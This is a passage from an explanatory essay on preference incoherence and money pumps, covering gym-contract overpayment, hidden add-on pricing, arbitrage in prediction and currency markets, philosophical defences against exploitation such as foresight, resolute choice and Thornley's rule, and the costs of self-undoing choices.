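In the best-documented cases, businesses profit from customers who misjudge what they will do later, overlook part of a price or put off cancelling. Traders profit from inconsistent prices, which usually come from different people. Preference cycles are rare in both kinds of case.

### Paying for visits that never happen

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. At two of the clubs, a monthly contract cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. People could also pay $12 per visit or $100 for ten visits. The third club offered similar options at lower prices.

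Employers paid part of the fee for many members, so the researchers focused on 866 people who took out a monthly contract and paid for it themselves. In their first six months, these members paid about $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have spent less by paying per visit. Among those who joined early in the study, the average member paid $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with ten-visit passes.

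Members were also slow to leave. On average, monthly members stayed enrolled for 2.3 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187 each. Someone who never plans to return loses about $2.33 a day by staying enrolled. Even if cancelling were less than $10 worth of trouble on only one day in five, a member with accurate foresight would wait less than five days on average to cancel. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet after 14 months they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled.

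Annual members, by contrast, lost nothing on average over their whole membership. They overpaid in the first year, paying about $15 a visit, but then the contract ended and many infrequent visitors didn't renew. Annual members also went slightly more often from the start, so the automatic ending can't explain all of the difference.

People may have chosen the monthly contract because they overestimated how often they would go. The researchers asked 48 health club users in a Californian shopping mall how many visits they expected to make the next month. The average answer was 9.5, more than twice the New England members' actual average of 4.2. At 9.5 visits, an $80 contract would cost about $8.40 a visit and be a sensible purchase. When the researchers told them to assume five visits a month, 30 preferred the passes. But 18 still chose a $70 contract over $50 worth of visits, so wrong forecasts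 may not be the whole explanation.

Some gym members may want a flat fee because it makes each extra visit free, which encourages them to go. This could explain why they chose the contract, but not why they kept paying after they had stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, though pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

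An overconfident member isn't necessarily incoherent, because a consistent set of beliefs can include a wrong forecast. The member is incoherent if their tastes change as those of Laibson and Yariv's consumers do, so that in January they want to exercise in March, but in March they prefer to stay at home. Neither changing preferences nor bad forecasts require a preference cycle, and we can't tell from attendance records how much of the $614 comes from each.

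The clubs spent almost nothing to earn this money. They offered everyone the same menu, so they didn't need to work out which members would stop coming. They also didn't need to persuade anyone a second time, because customers agree only once to a contract that renews itself, whereas in a money pump they must agree to every swap.

### Why rivals don't warn the customers

Competition doesn't seem to have removed these contracts, though a club could have tried to win customers by telling them how much they were wasting elsewhere. When DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 health clubs around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract with automatic payments and 82 let people pay by the visit.

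In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain why a firm may gain nothing from a warning like that. They study products with hidden add-on prices, such as a printer that needs expensive ink. Firms have a reason to hide the price because some buyers don't think about the ink at all. If every buyer realized that a hidden price is probably high, firms would have no reason to hide it.

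Suppose a printer costs $100 to make and the ink it will use costs $20. Firms charge $100 for the ink, earning $80 from each buyer who overlooked it. Other buyers know about the ink and refill their cartridges, which costs them $30 in money and effort. If half of the buyers are unaware, the ink earns an average profit of $40 per printer sold, and competition pushes the printer's price down to $60.

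| | Printer | Ink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware buyer | $60 | $100 | $160 |
| Aware buyer who refills cartridges | $60 | $30 | $90 |
| Buyer from an honest rival | $100 | $20 | $120 |

Suppose a rival sells printers and ink at cost and advertises what the other firms charge for ink. Buyers who were unaware of the ink price now know it, but they do best by buying another firm's $60 printer and refilling the cartridges. The rival has paid to educate people who then shop elsewhere. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it can happen even when advertising is free.

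The firms in this example make no profit overall, because they use the money they take from unaware buyers to lower the price of printers for everyone. In *Shrouded Attributes*, a lecture on the model, Sarver (2024) emphasizes that inefficient prices can persist even when competition drives profits to zero. In the example, refilling a cartridge uses $30 of resources to replace ink that costs $20 to make. Compared with honest pricing, unaware buyers lose $40 each, and aware buyers gain only $30.

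Gabaix and Laibson's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much buyers lose in any real market. But it shows that a firm can keep exploiting a mistake even when its rivals know about it. This works best when buyers can easily avoid the mistake once someone points it out. If the aware buyers couldn't refill cartridges, they would pay $160 for the printer and its ink, and the honest rival would win them over by charging $120 in total.

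### Prediction markets

Prices can be inconsistent with one another even if every trader is coherent. On the prediction market Polymarket, people buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose the shares for the three possible winners of an election cost 40, 30 and 25 cents. Someone who buys one of each pays 95 cents and is certain to collect $1. This is a Dutch book, but the prices may be inconsistent only because they come from three sellers with different opinions.

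Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made $39.6 million from such contradictions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They examined 86 million orders and grouped those that the same account placed within about an hour. If an account had bought shares covering every outcome for less than their guaranteed payout, the researchers counted the difference as profit. They also counted some sales above the guaranteed payout, and did not require traders to cover very unlikely outcomes.

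Traders made about $29 million from markets with several outcomes, and over $10 million from the "yes" and "no" shares on a single outcome. The most successful account made about $2 million from roughly 4,000 trades, or about $500 each. In one extreme case, an account made nearly $59,000 from a single trade by buying both "yes" and "no" shares for less than 2 cents each. Contradictions between separate but logically related markets are much harder to find, and traders made only about $95,000 from them.

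The hour-long window may inflate the total. Suppose a trader buys a "yes" share for 50 cents, the news changes, and half an hour later they buy a "no" share for 40 cents. The pair cost 90 cents and will pay $1, which looks like a riskless profit of 10 cents even if the prices of "yes" and "no" shares always added up to $1. In that case, the trader made a successful bet and then closed it.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 for the same period with a much stricter method. They counted a profit only if the trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or acquired certain sets of "no" shares and, within about ten seconds, used a Polymarket tool to convert them into cash and other shares. They also left out "yes" and "no" pairs on a single outcome, because Polymarket shows the two as mirror images of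 one list of orders. In a week of data from 2026, the two sides failed to match only 20 times, apparently because of glitches in the data feed.

The larger estimate, $39.6 million, probably includes many ordinary bets. The smaller one misses traders who took longer or bought an incomplete set, but it is likely closer to what traders can earn from contradictory prices alone. Polymarket handled over $3.7 billion during the 2024 US elections, so even the larger estimate is at most about 1% of trading over the period.

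Some apparent profits do not come from mistakes. Gebele and colleagues excluded three accounts that seemed to make $381,748 in seven minutes one evening in December 2025. Prices in the rest of the market barely moved, and they suspect that related accounts were passing money to each other.

The typical gain has also shrunk. Until July 2024, the median profit from using the conversion tool was about $1. It fell to around 20 cents over the following year and a half, and to about 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues think more competition is a likely reason, though the mix of markets also changed.

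Inconsistent prices are more likely to persist when traders have to tie up money to exploit them. Polymarket's conversion tool works only on "no" shares, so a trader who buys a complete set of "yes" shares has to wait for the result. In data from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 profitable gaps that would have required converting "yes" shares to "no" shares, and only 36 that traders could exploit with the tool. A set that costs 99 cents and pays $1 in six months returns about 2% a year, which may be less than a savings account would pay.

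The small number of shares for sale also limits profits. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, monitored 173 basketball games over a month. They looked at pairs of bets where at least one had to win, such as a bet that the favourite wins and a bet that the underdog either wins or loses by only one point. They found 290 occasions when a pair cost less than the $1 that a winning bet pays. A trader with $100 to spend each time would have made $559.59, or about $3.20 a game, before paying for computers and software. On three-quarters of these occasions, there weren't enough shares at the right price to spend the full $100.

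### Currencies

Currency traders look for similar contradictions among exchange rates. Suppose €1 buys $1.2065, $1 buys ¥115.72, and ¥139.60 buys €1. A trader who changes €10 million into dollars, then into yen, then back into euros gains €1,159. These trades form a money pump, with the market in the position of the incoherent agent.

In *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market*, Fenn, Howison and colleagues (2008) checked the exchange rates at which a bank's customers could actually trade, every second for four weeks in October 2005. Triangular arbitrage opportunities came up thousands of times, but 95% lasted five seconds or less, and most were worth less than a hundredth of a percent of the money exchanged.

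A trader who staked €1 million on every opportunity between euros, dollars and yen would have made just under €400,000 over the four weeks, before about €102,000 in fees. But this assumes that the trader completed more than 17,000 sets of three exchanges without a failure. If one of the prices changes before the third exchange is complete, the trader is left with a currency they didn't want. On a stake of €1 million, a completed set earned less than €50 on average, while a failed one cost about €150. The trader therefore had to complete about 80% of the sets to break even before fees. Fenn and colleagues consider this unrealistic with so many rivals attempting the same trades.

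Kozhan and Tham, in *How riskless is "riskless" arbitrage?*, argue that rival traders create much of this danger. When several traders rush to exploit the same price gap, some complete only part of the trade and may lose money getting out of it.

Faster computers made the gaps even harder to exploit. *Free Lunch! Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2012) found that the chance of a gap disappearing within one second rose from less than 50% in 1999 to about 90% by 2009. During that time, banks began to connect their computers directly to the trading platform. *Execution Risk and Arbitrage Opportunities in the Foreign Exchange Markets* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) allowed for failed trades and costs, and estimated that attempts to exploit a gap made money on average before 2005 and lost money afterwards.

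Gaps can be more profitable in younger markets. According to *Empirical Analysis of Indirect Internal Conversions in Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2020), traders who made the same kind of three-way exchange between cryptocurrencies profited about 95% of the time. Their average return after costs was 0.093%, or $9.30 on a $10,000 trade.

### Could anyone exploit one person's cycle in the same way?

Gyms and printer makers can make the same offer to thousands of people without learning anything about them individually. Market traders can't choose whom they deal with, but the prices they need are public, so a program can search those prices for contradictions without asking anyone about their preferences. All of these businesses and traders can repeat their transactions with little effort. A gym collects its fee automatically, and a trading program can place an order in milliseconds.

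Profits seem to last longer when people are slower to notice the loss. A gym member's bill is the same whether they went ten times or never, and it doesn't show what a pass would have cost. In the currency market, many traders watch for inconsistent prices, and the gaps now close within seconds. The gym clubs could therefore make hundreds of dollars from one customer over several years, while a trader using Polymarket's conversion tool now typically makes a few cents at a time.

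A private preference cycle is harder to exploit because no public price reveals it. An exploiter usually has to question each person, but some cycles are common enough to make this unnecessary. Birnbaum estimated that at least a third of the students had the same cycle in three of the sets of gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed. A seller could offer everyone the same sequence of swaps and profit from those who had the cycle. But this would work only with carefully designed gambles, and only if the customer agreed to every swap.

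The loss would also be unusually easy to notice, because after three swaps the customer has the original gamble back and less money. In the experiments that exploited preference reversals, the losses were much harder to notice, yet most people stopped making the mistake within a few rounds.

Needing Anna's consent for every swap limits how much the guitar dealer in the earlier example is likely to take from her. To take $614, the amount the average monthly gym member overpaid, he would need her to accept 154 offers in a row at $4 each. If she has a 90% chance of accepting each offer, the chance that she accepts all 154 is about one in 11 million.

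## Can an agent keep inconsistent preferences and refuse the losing trades?

Anna could keep her preferences and protect her money by saying no to the guitar dealer at the right moment. Philosophers and economists have suggested several ways for an agent to do this. We can try each on the agent from the first section, which owns item A and $100. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A trader offers it C, then B, then A again, and accepting all three swaps would cost it $3.

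### Seeing the trades coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who sees that a series of trades will end in a loss can stop trading. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote. He was rejecting the assumption that the agent judges each offer as though no more were coming.

The agent can do this by backward induction, which means predicting what it would do at the last offer and using that prediction to decide about the earlier ones.

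1. At the third offer, the agent would own B and $98. It prefers A and $97, so it would accept.
2. At the second offer, it would own C and $99. Accepting B would lead to A and $97, which it likes less than C and $99, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C and $99. It prefers this to A and $100, so it accepts.

The agent makes one swap and stops with something it prefers to what it had. Rabinowicz proves in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that if a refusal ends the trading, an agent that reasons this way always stops before completing a round. The agent also acts on its preferences throughout, since it turns down B at the second offer only because it knows it wouldn't keep B.

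The agent does need to know which offers are coming. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that it knows, because losing to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. But an agent's ignorance still affects how much it will lose. If Anna has no idea what the dealer will offer next, she can't use foresight to avoid the $12 she would pay for a full round.

### A trader who keeps asking

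Rabinowicz also found a way to exploit an agent with foresight. Suppose the trader will make exactly three offers and will repeat any offer that the agent refuses. The agent can again work backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | What the agent owns | Where accepting leads | Where refusing leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B, $98 | A, $97 | B, $98 |
| Third | C, $99 | B, $98 | C, $99 |
| Third | A, $100 | C, $99 | A, $100 |
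| Second | C, $99 | A, $97 | B, $98 |
| Second | A, $100 | B, $98 | C, $99 |
| First | A, $100 | A, $97 | B, $98 |

In every row, the agent prefers the result of accepting, so it makes all three swaps and loses $3. Refusing an offer no longer ends the trading. The agent just makes one swap fewer and finishes one step earlier in the cycle, with an item it likes less. The same happens with any number of offers, as long as the payments never reverse the agent's preferences, so with 99 offers it would lose $99. But if the agent doesn't know how many offers are coming, it can't reason back from the last one.

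A common objection is that backward induction requires too much self-trust. An agent that has just made a mistake may reasonably doubt that it will choose well later. Suppose our agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would get confused and refuse the other two, leaving it with C and $99. If it refuses the first offer, it expects to accept the next two and finish with B and $98. It prefers B to C, so it refuses. This spoils the trader's plan, but the agent ends up with B and $98, which it likes less than the A and $97 that the pump would have left it with.

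Persistence can also defeat foresight about bets. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, an agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will become too sceptical of some claim by tomorrow. It would then give the claim a probability of 1/2, when it now thinks the right figure in that case would be 3/4. A bookmaker offers three bets, each at a price that will seem fair when the agent is offered it:

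- **Today:** the agent pays $1 and gets $5 if it becomes sceptical.
- **Today:** the agent pays $15 and gets $20 if the claim is true, with a refund if it doesn't become sceptical.
- **Tomorrow, if it has become sceptical:** the agent gets $10 and must pay $20 if the claim is true.

If the agent doesn't become sceptical, it loses $1 on the first bet. If it does, it gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the other two together, a net loss of $1. Refusing today's bets won't help if the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's bet anyway, since the agent knows it will accept. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet, the agent's best choice is to take today's bets too. This agent may have good reason to distrust its future self. Rabinowicz concludes that being open to exploitation doesn't by itself prove that an agent is irrational.

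### Paying the trader to go away

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that needs much less self-trust. The trader first asks the agent for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he offers to swap B for A at no charge. If it refuses that too, he offers C for A, again at no charge. Trading ends as soon as the agent accepts anything.

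At the third offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second, it would take B, because refusing would leave it with C. At the first, it can therefore pay $1 and keep A or refuse and end up with B, and it chooses to pay. Because accepting any offer ends the trading, the agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake, only to trust that it will choose well as long as it has chosen well so far.

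The trader can ask for more by preparing a longer list of offers, each one cent cheaper than the last. This is how Gustafsson and Rabinowicz get an agent to pay over $1 million. But a list that starts at $1 million and falls by a cent at a time has about 100 million offers, and the agent will pay only if it believes the trader would go through with them. Even in the short version, the trader must own B and C and be willing to hand them over. If the agent thinks the trader is bluffing, it can refuse and expect to keep A for nothing.

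Foresight can also lead the agent to turn down free money. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes another problem in which backward induction is self-defeating. Suppose the trader now offers B for A, then C for B, then A and an extra 50 cents for C, all at no charge. By accepting all three swaps, the agent would get A back and gain 50 cents. But it would refuse the last swap, because it prefers C to A by more than 50 cents. Foreseeing this, it would refuse the second swap, because it prefers B to C, and therefore also the first, because it prefers A to B.

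Tom Dougherty's "deluxe" money pump (2014) doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers a unit of C for its A, a unit of B for one of its Cs, and a unit of A for one of its Bs and a small fee. Whatever the agent does about the other offers, each swap gives it a unit it prefers to the one it gives up. After all three swaps, it has one unit of each again but less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only if the agent's preferences don't depend on how many units it already has, and if accepting one offer doesn't affect its later choices. These conditions may hold for a few shares in a large portfolio, but the first usually fails for goods like guitars, because most people want a second one less than the first.

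Similar schemes may work against agents with no preference cycle. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, people with such preferences can be led to pay for something they could have kept for free. Their argument doesn't assume that people expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

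### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which an agent compares all the outcomes it could end up with, picks one, and follows the plan that leads there. In the original pump, the agent can finish with A and $100, C and $99, B and $98, or A and $97. It would never pick A and $97 when A and $100 is available. If it picks B and $98, it accepts two swaps and refuses the third. If it picks A and $100, it refuses every offer, and this plan also works against the persistent trader and the one who asks for $1 to go away.

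A resolute agent has to be able to choose from the full set of options, which isn't easy when for every option there is another it prefers. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge one of the options worth choosing, and vicious if it can't, in which case the agent has no plan to stick to.

Resolute choice relies on the idea that options an agent can no longer reach can still matter to its decisions. The economist Mark Machina defended this idea in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). He describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. But she has no reason to toss again, because Benjamin has already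 had his chance. Machina was defending people who violate the independence axiom, not people with preference cycles, but our agent could likewise count the A it gave up as a reason to refuse B.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. Suppose it plans to finish with B and $98, and the trader offers it A for another $1. If it still prefers A and $97 to B and $98, refusing goes against that preference. If making the plan changed its preferences, it avoids the pump because they are no longer cyclic. The agent might instead value keeping to its plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent can no longer keep A for free.

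Rabinowicz is more sympathetic to resoluteness. He regards it as a useful form of self-control that people have to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. He compares an agent who lacks it to a couple who share their property. Suppose they own a cottage. She prefers a flat to the cottage and the cottage to a boat, while he prefers the boat to the flat. A dealer can get her to swap the cottage for the flat, him to swap the flat for the boat, and her to swap the boat for the cottage, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, but they lose money because neither controls what the other does.

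Arif Ahmed defended cyclic preferences in another way in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017). His agent avoids, where it can, any choice that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. It would never pick "A and $99" from a list that also includes "A and $100", so it refuses to pay the trader $1 to go away. It then swaps A for B at the second offer. The trader makes no money, but the agent ends up with B, which it likes less than A and $99.

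Gustafsson answers with a money pump in which this agent loses money whatever it chooses. Suppose the agent has a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal probability, and would pay $2 to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader asks for $1 now. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait until it knows which item it has won, then offer to swap that item for one it prefers, for $2. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing would leave it with the same one-in-three chance of each item but cost it $2. It therefore pays the $1. Ahmed's rule can't help, because both outcomes are worse than keeping the ticket for free.

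Ahmed argues that his agent avoids exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters a great deal to how much they cost. An agent that reliably follows a plan will keep its money even if its reasons for following the plan are irrational.

### Remembering what it turned down

An agent can also protect itself with a rule about its past choices. Elliott Thornley suggests never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In the original pump, the agent accepts C and so turns down A. When the trader offers B, the agent refuses because it prefers A to B. It keeps C and $99, as it would with foresight, but without having to predict any offers.

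A simpler rule, under which the agent never buys back something it gave up, would stop the trading too late. The agent would swap A for C and C for B, then refuse to return to A. It would be left with B and $98, which it likes less than the A and $97 it would have had without the rule.

Like resolute choice, Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on the past. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, questions why arguments that ignore the past should guide our view of rationality, though it doesn't defend cyclic preferences. If the agent's preferences are cyclic, the rule can require it to act against one of them. With the trader who asks for $1 to go away, the agent refuses to pay, then refuses B because B is worse than the A and $99 it turned down. When the trader offers C, the agent has to refuse again because C is worse than B, even though it prefers C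 to the A it owns.

The rule can even leave the agent with no permitted choice. Suppose the persistent trader offers B a second time. The agent can't accept, because it has turned down A and prefers A to B. But it can't keep C either, because it has now turned down B and prefers B to C. It needs another rule for these cases, such as keeping whatever it has.

Thornley designed the rule for incomplete preferences, where it works much better. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and can't rank it against a wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or taken from either one. It might swap the egg for the album, then pay $1 to swap back. Thornley's rule forbids the second swap, because the egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg the agent gave up. Refusing doesn't go against any preference, since the agent doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never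 requires an agent to go against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards.

This is part of Thornley's argument that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated choices. The Dutch book theorems restrict only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent that can't rank the egg and the album doesn't maximize expected utility, but if it follows the rule, it never has to make a dominated choice.

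Gustafsson rejects this kind of defence too. He argues that by the second swap the agent can no longer keep the egg for free, so its earlier chance to do so gives it no reason to refuse the offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he constructs a longer pump that would make such an agent pay, but that pump assumes the agent ignores what it turned down earlier. Thornley is asking what capable agents will do, not what rationality requires of them, and an agent may follow the rule simply because it saves money.

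One critic replied to Thornley with a small theorem about an agent that can put a price on any swap and can't be money-pumped. If such an agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it would have to be paid to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles, not every departure from expected utility. It also assumes completeness, because it gives every swap a price. The two largely agreed on the mathematics, and the critic's main complaint was that Thornley read plain-English descriptions of theorems too literally, since they can't list every assumption.

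John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives a more practical reply. It treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of parts that can each veto a trade, and argues that the parts can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two swaps is offered. One would give the first part 10 units of what it wants and take 4 from the second part, and the other would do the reverse. Without an agreement, the part that would lose vetoes whichever swap comes up. If both parts agree beforehand to accept either swap, each gains (10 − 4)/2 = 3 units on average. An agent that always uses its vetoes is safe from money pumps but misses these gains.

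### Refusing to trade at all

An agent's simplest defence is to refuse every offer and keep what it has, which works against every pump in this section. But the pump assumes that an agent that prefers C to A would pay at least a little to switch. If the agent has that preference and still refuses, it isn't acting on that preference.

The economist Michael Mandler argued in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Intransitivity of Choice* (2005) that keeping what you have can be reasonable if you can't rank the options. Someone who can't compare the egg with the album can keep whichever they own. Their choices may look inconsistent to an observer, because what they choose depends on which item they started with. But they aren't ignoring any preference, and they can't end up with something worse than they had.

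People seem reluctant to trade. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to 22 of 44 students at Cornell University and let them trade. Since the mugs were given out at random, about half of the 22 students who valued them most should have started without one, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. No more than four did in any of the four rounds of trading. The typical owner wanted at least $5.25 for a mug, while the typical non-owner would pay no more than about $2.25 to $2.75. When the same students traded tokens with a fixed cash value, the number of trades was close to the prediction, so they understood how the market worked.

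This tendency to value something more because you own it is called the endowment effect. In another of the experiments, the typical owner would sell a mug for $7.12. Other students, who didn't own a mug but could choose between one and cash, typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the difference came from owning the mug beforehand.

It is hard to say how much an owner loses by refusing to sell. If owning the mug has really made it worth $7.12 to them, they lose nothing by refusing $5. If we judge by what the other students thought a mug was worth, the owner gives up $5 − $3.12 = $1.88.

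Experienced traders seem less attached to what they own. The economist John List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people at a sports card show one of two collectibles of similar value, then offered to exchange it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with 23% of other visitors. Among those visitors, frequent traders accepted about as often as the dealers, but only about 7% of inexperienced ones did. Experience may reduce the endowment effect, or people who feel it less may trade more, but in either case reluctance to trade gives the least protection to the people who trade most often.

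The cost of refusing every offer depends on what else the agent turns down. Suppose that in one year our agent meets the original pump once and also gets five good offers unrelated to the cycle. Each good offer charges $1 to swap something the agent has for something it values $3 more, so accepting all five would gain it $10.

| What the agent does | Result of the pump | Gain from good offers | Total |
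|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every swap it prefers | −$3 | $10 | $7 |
| Refuses every swap | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Follows Thornley's rule | −$1, with C instead of A | $10 | $9, with C instead of A |

If the agent refuses every swap, it saves $3 but gives up $10, which leaves it $7 worse off than if it had let the trader exploit it. Thornley's rule stops the pump after one swap and doesn't block any good swaps, though the agent has to remember what it turned down. Refusing everything would leave the agent better off only if it would otherwise go round the cycle at least four times for every five good offers. That seems unlikely for people, given how hard it is to find real money pumps.

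## What does incoherence waste when nobody exploits it?

Dealers can't exploit an agent that refuses every trade, but the agent can still waste money and effort on its own. It might save by one rule and spend by another, or start a job one day and undo it the next. Some inconsistencies cost a few cents a month, while others can cancel out most of an agent's work.

### Mistakes close to the best choice

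In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described behaviour as near-rational when it falls short of the best choice by too little to be worth correcting. Quite large mistakes can meet this standard, because payoffs are often almost flat around the best choice. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level, so a small step in any direction barely takes you down. If an agent misses the best choice by an amount d,

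**loss ≈ ½ × curvature × d²**

The curvature is the size of the payoff's second derivative at its peak, which measures how sharply the payoff bends there. If the payoff is −(x − 10)², the best choice is 10 and the curvature is 2. Missing by 1 lowers the payoff by 1, but missing by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01.

*Quick-Fixing* (Andre, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a household that lives for two periods and gets an unexpected 5% more income in the first. If its usual income is $1,000 a period, the windfall is $50. The paper uses the logarithm of spending as the utility function, so the household does best to spend $1,025 in each period. Spending the whole windfall at once leaves it as well off as spending $1,024.70 in each period, so the mistake costs it about 30 cents a period. Spending a $500 windfall at once would cost it about $25 a period, which is more than 80 times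 the loss from a windfall only ten times as large.

Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, estimated what consumers lose if they ignore the future and spend exactly what they earn each quarter. The loss was typically under $1 a quarter, and in some settings under 10 cents. Someone who waits for a cheque to arrive before spending more, instead of starting when they hear it is coming, may lose a few cents. Cochrane concluded that economists can't expect people to follow the theory this closely, since small costs of gathering information or moving money would outweigh the benefit. But he took his settings from tests on national data. One household's income usually varies much more than the national average, so a household with irregular earnings could lose much more.

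Andre and colleagues asked about 5,000 US households how they would change their spending over three months after gaining or losing amounts from $50 to $10,000. For the $50 changes, 68% used one of four simple rules, such as spending every gain and cutting back after every loss. They tended to drop the rule when the amounts were large. The researchers fitted a model to these answers and estimated that the rules cost households an average of $17 a quarter. The estimates ranged from 54 cents for the least expensive rule to $71.67 for keeping spending fixed whatever happened to income. The answers were hypothetical, and the model assumes that households plan perfectly whenever they drop their rule.

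These rules can make a household incoherent. A household that spends every $50 windfall but saves half of a $500 one will save nothing from ten $50 windfalls and $250 from a single $500 windfall, though the total is the same. No ordinary preference between spending and saving explains both choices, unless we count the effort of thinking about each payment.

Losses can shrink just as quickly when an agent chooses between separate options. If it misjudges the difference in value between two options by $1, always in favour of the worse one, it will choose wrongly only when the true difference is less than $1. If the differences are spread evenly between zero and $10, that happens in one choice out of ten and loses 50 cents on average, so the agent loses 5 cents per choice. If it misjudged by only 10 cents, it would lose 0.05 cents per choice. Most of the preference cycles that experimenters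 have found involve options close in value, so an agent that doesn't go round them repeatedly should lose little.

Some payoffs, though, drop abruptly at a threshold, so a small mistake can cause a large loss. A traveller who reaches the gate a minute after it closes misses the flight, just as someone who arrives an hour late does.

### Steps that undo earlier ones

An agent can lose much more if it works against itself. Suppose it takes 100 steps towards a goal, but ten of them undo earlier steps. Those ten cancel ten of the other 90, which leaves 80 steps of progress. In general, if a fraction f of the steps undo earlier ones,

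**net progress = (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f**

| Share of steps that undo earlier ones | Net progress | Time needed to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1.02 times as long |
| 10% | 80% | 1.25 times as long |
| 25% | 50% | Twice as long |
| 40% | 20% | Five times as long |
| 50% | 0% | Never |

Grace's two drivers, who keep taking the wheel from each other, lose time in this way. Say one wants to go north and the other south, and both drive at 50 miles an hour. If the southbound driver has the wheel for one hour out of ten, the car goes 450 miles north and 50 miles back, so it ends up 400 miles north when it could have been 500 miles north.

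The loss depends on how far the two goals conflict. If the second driver wanted to go east, the car would end up 450 miles north and 50 miles east, so the northbound driver would lose 50 miles instead of 100. If the two drivers wanted to visit different shops in the same northern town, changing drivers would waste almost no miles until they got there.

AI Impacts describes a much milder conflict, in a creature that is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It might trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and later trade the red one back for ten, but it can't lose more than five blue balls each time it does this. It would behave much like a creature that always values a red ball at twelve blue ones, but a little more wastefully.

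The formula assumes that undoing a step takes as much effort as the step itself. But a writer who deletes a tenth of their pages loses only the time spent writing them, or about 10% of their work. Other steps are harder to undo. If one of the chief executives in Grace's other example spent $10 million on a textile mill and the next paid $2 million to close it, the company would have spent $12 million to get back to where it was.

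Some reversals aren't wasteful. A builder takes down scaffolding because it has done its job, and a programmer who removes a change after a failed test has learned that the change doesn't work. So we can't measure incoherence just by counting reversals. Similarly, an AI model that takes a different approach each time it attempts a task loses work only if one attempt spoils what another achieved.

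### Two choices on one sheet of paper

The drivers can see that they are getting in each other's way. People who decide each choice separately, although the outcomes combine, may not notice any conflict. Psychologists and economists call this habit narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, tested it with a pair of decisions adapted from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read both before answering:

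- **First decision:** (A) gain £2.40 for certain, or (B) take a 25% chance of gaining £10.
- **Second decision:** (C) lose £7.50 for certain, or (D) take a 75% chance of losing £10.

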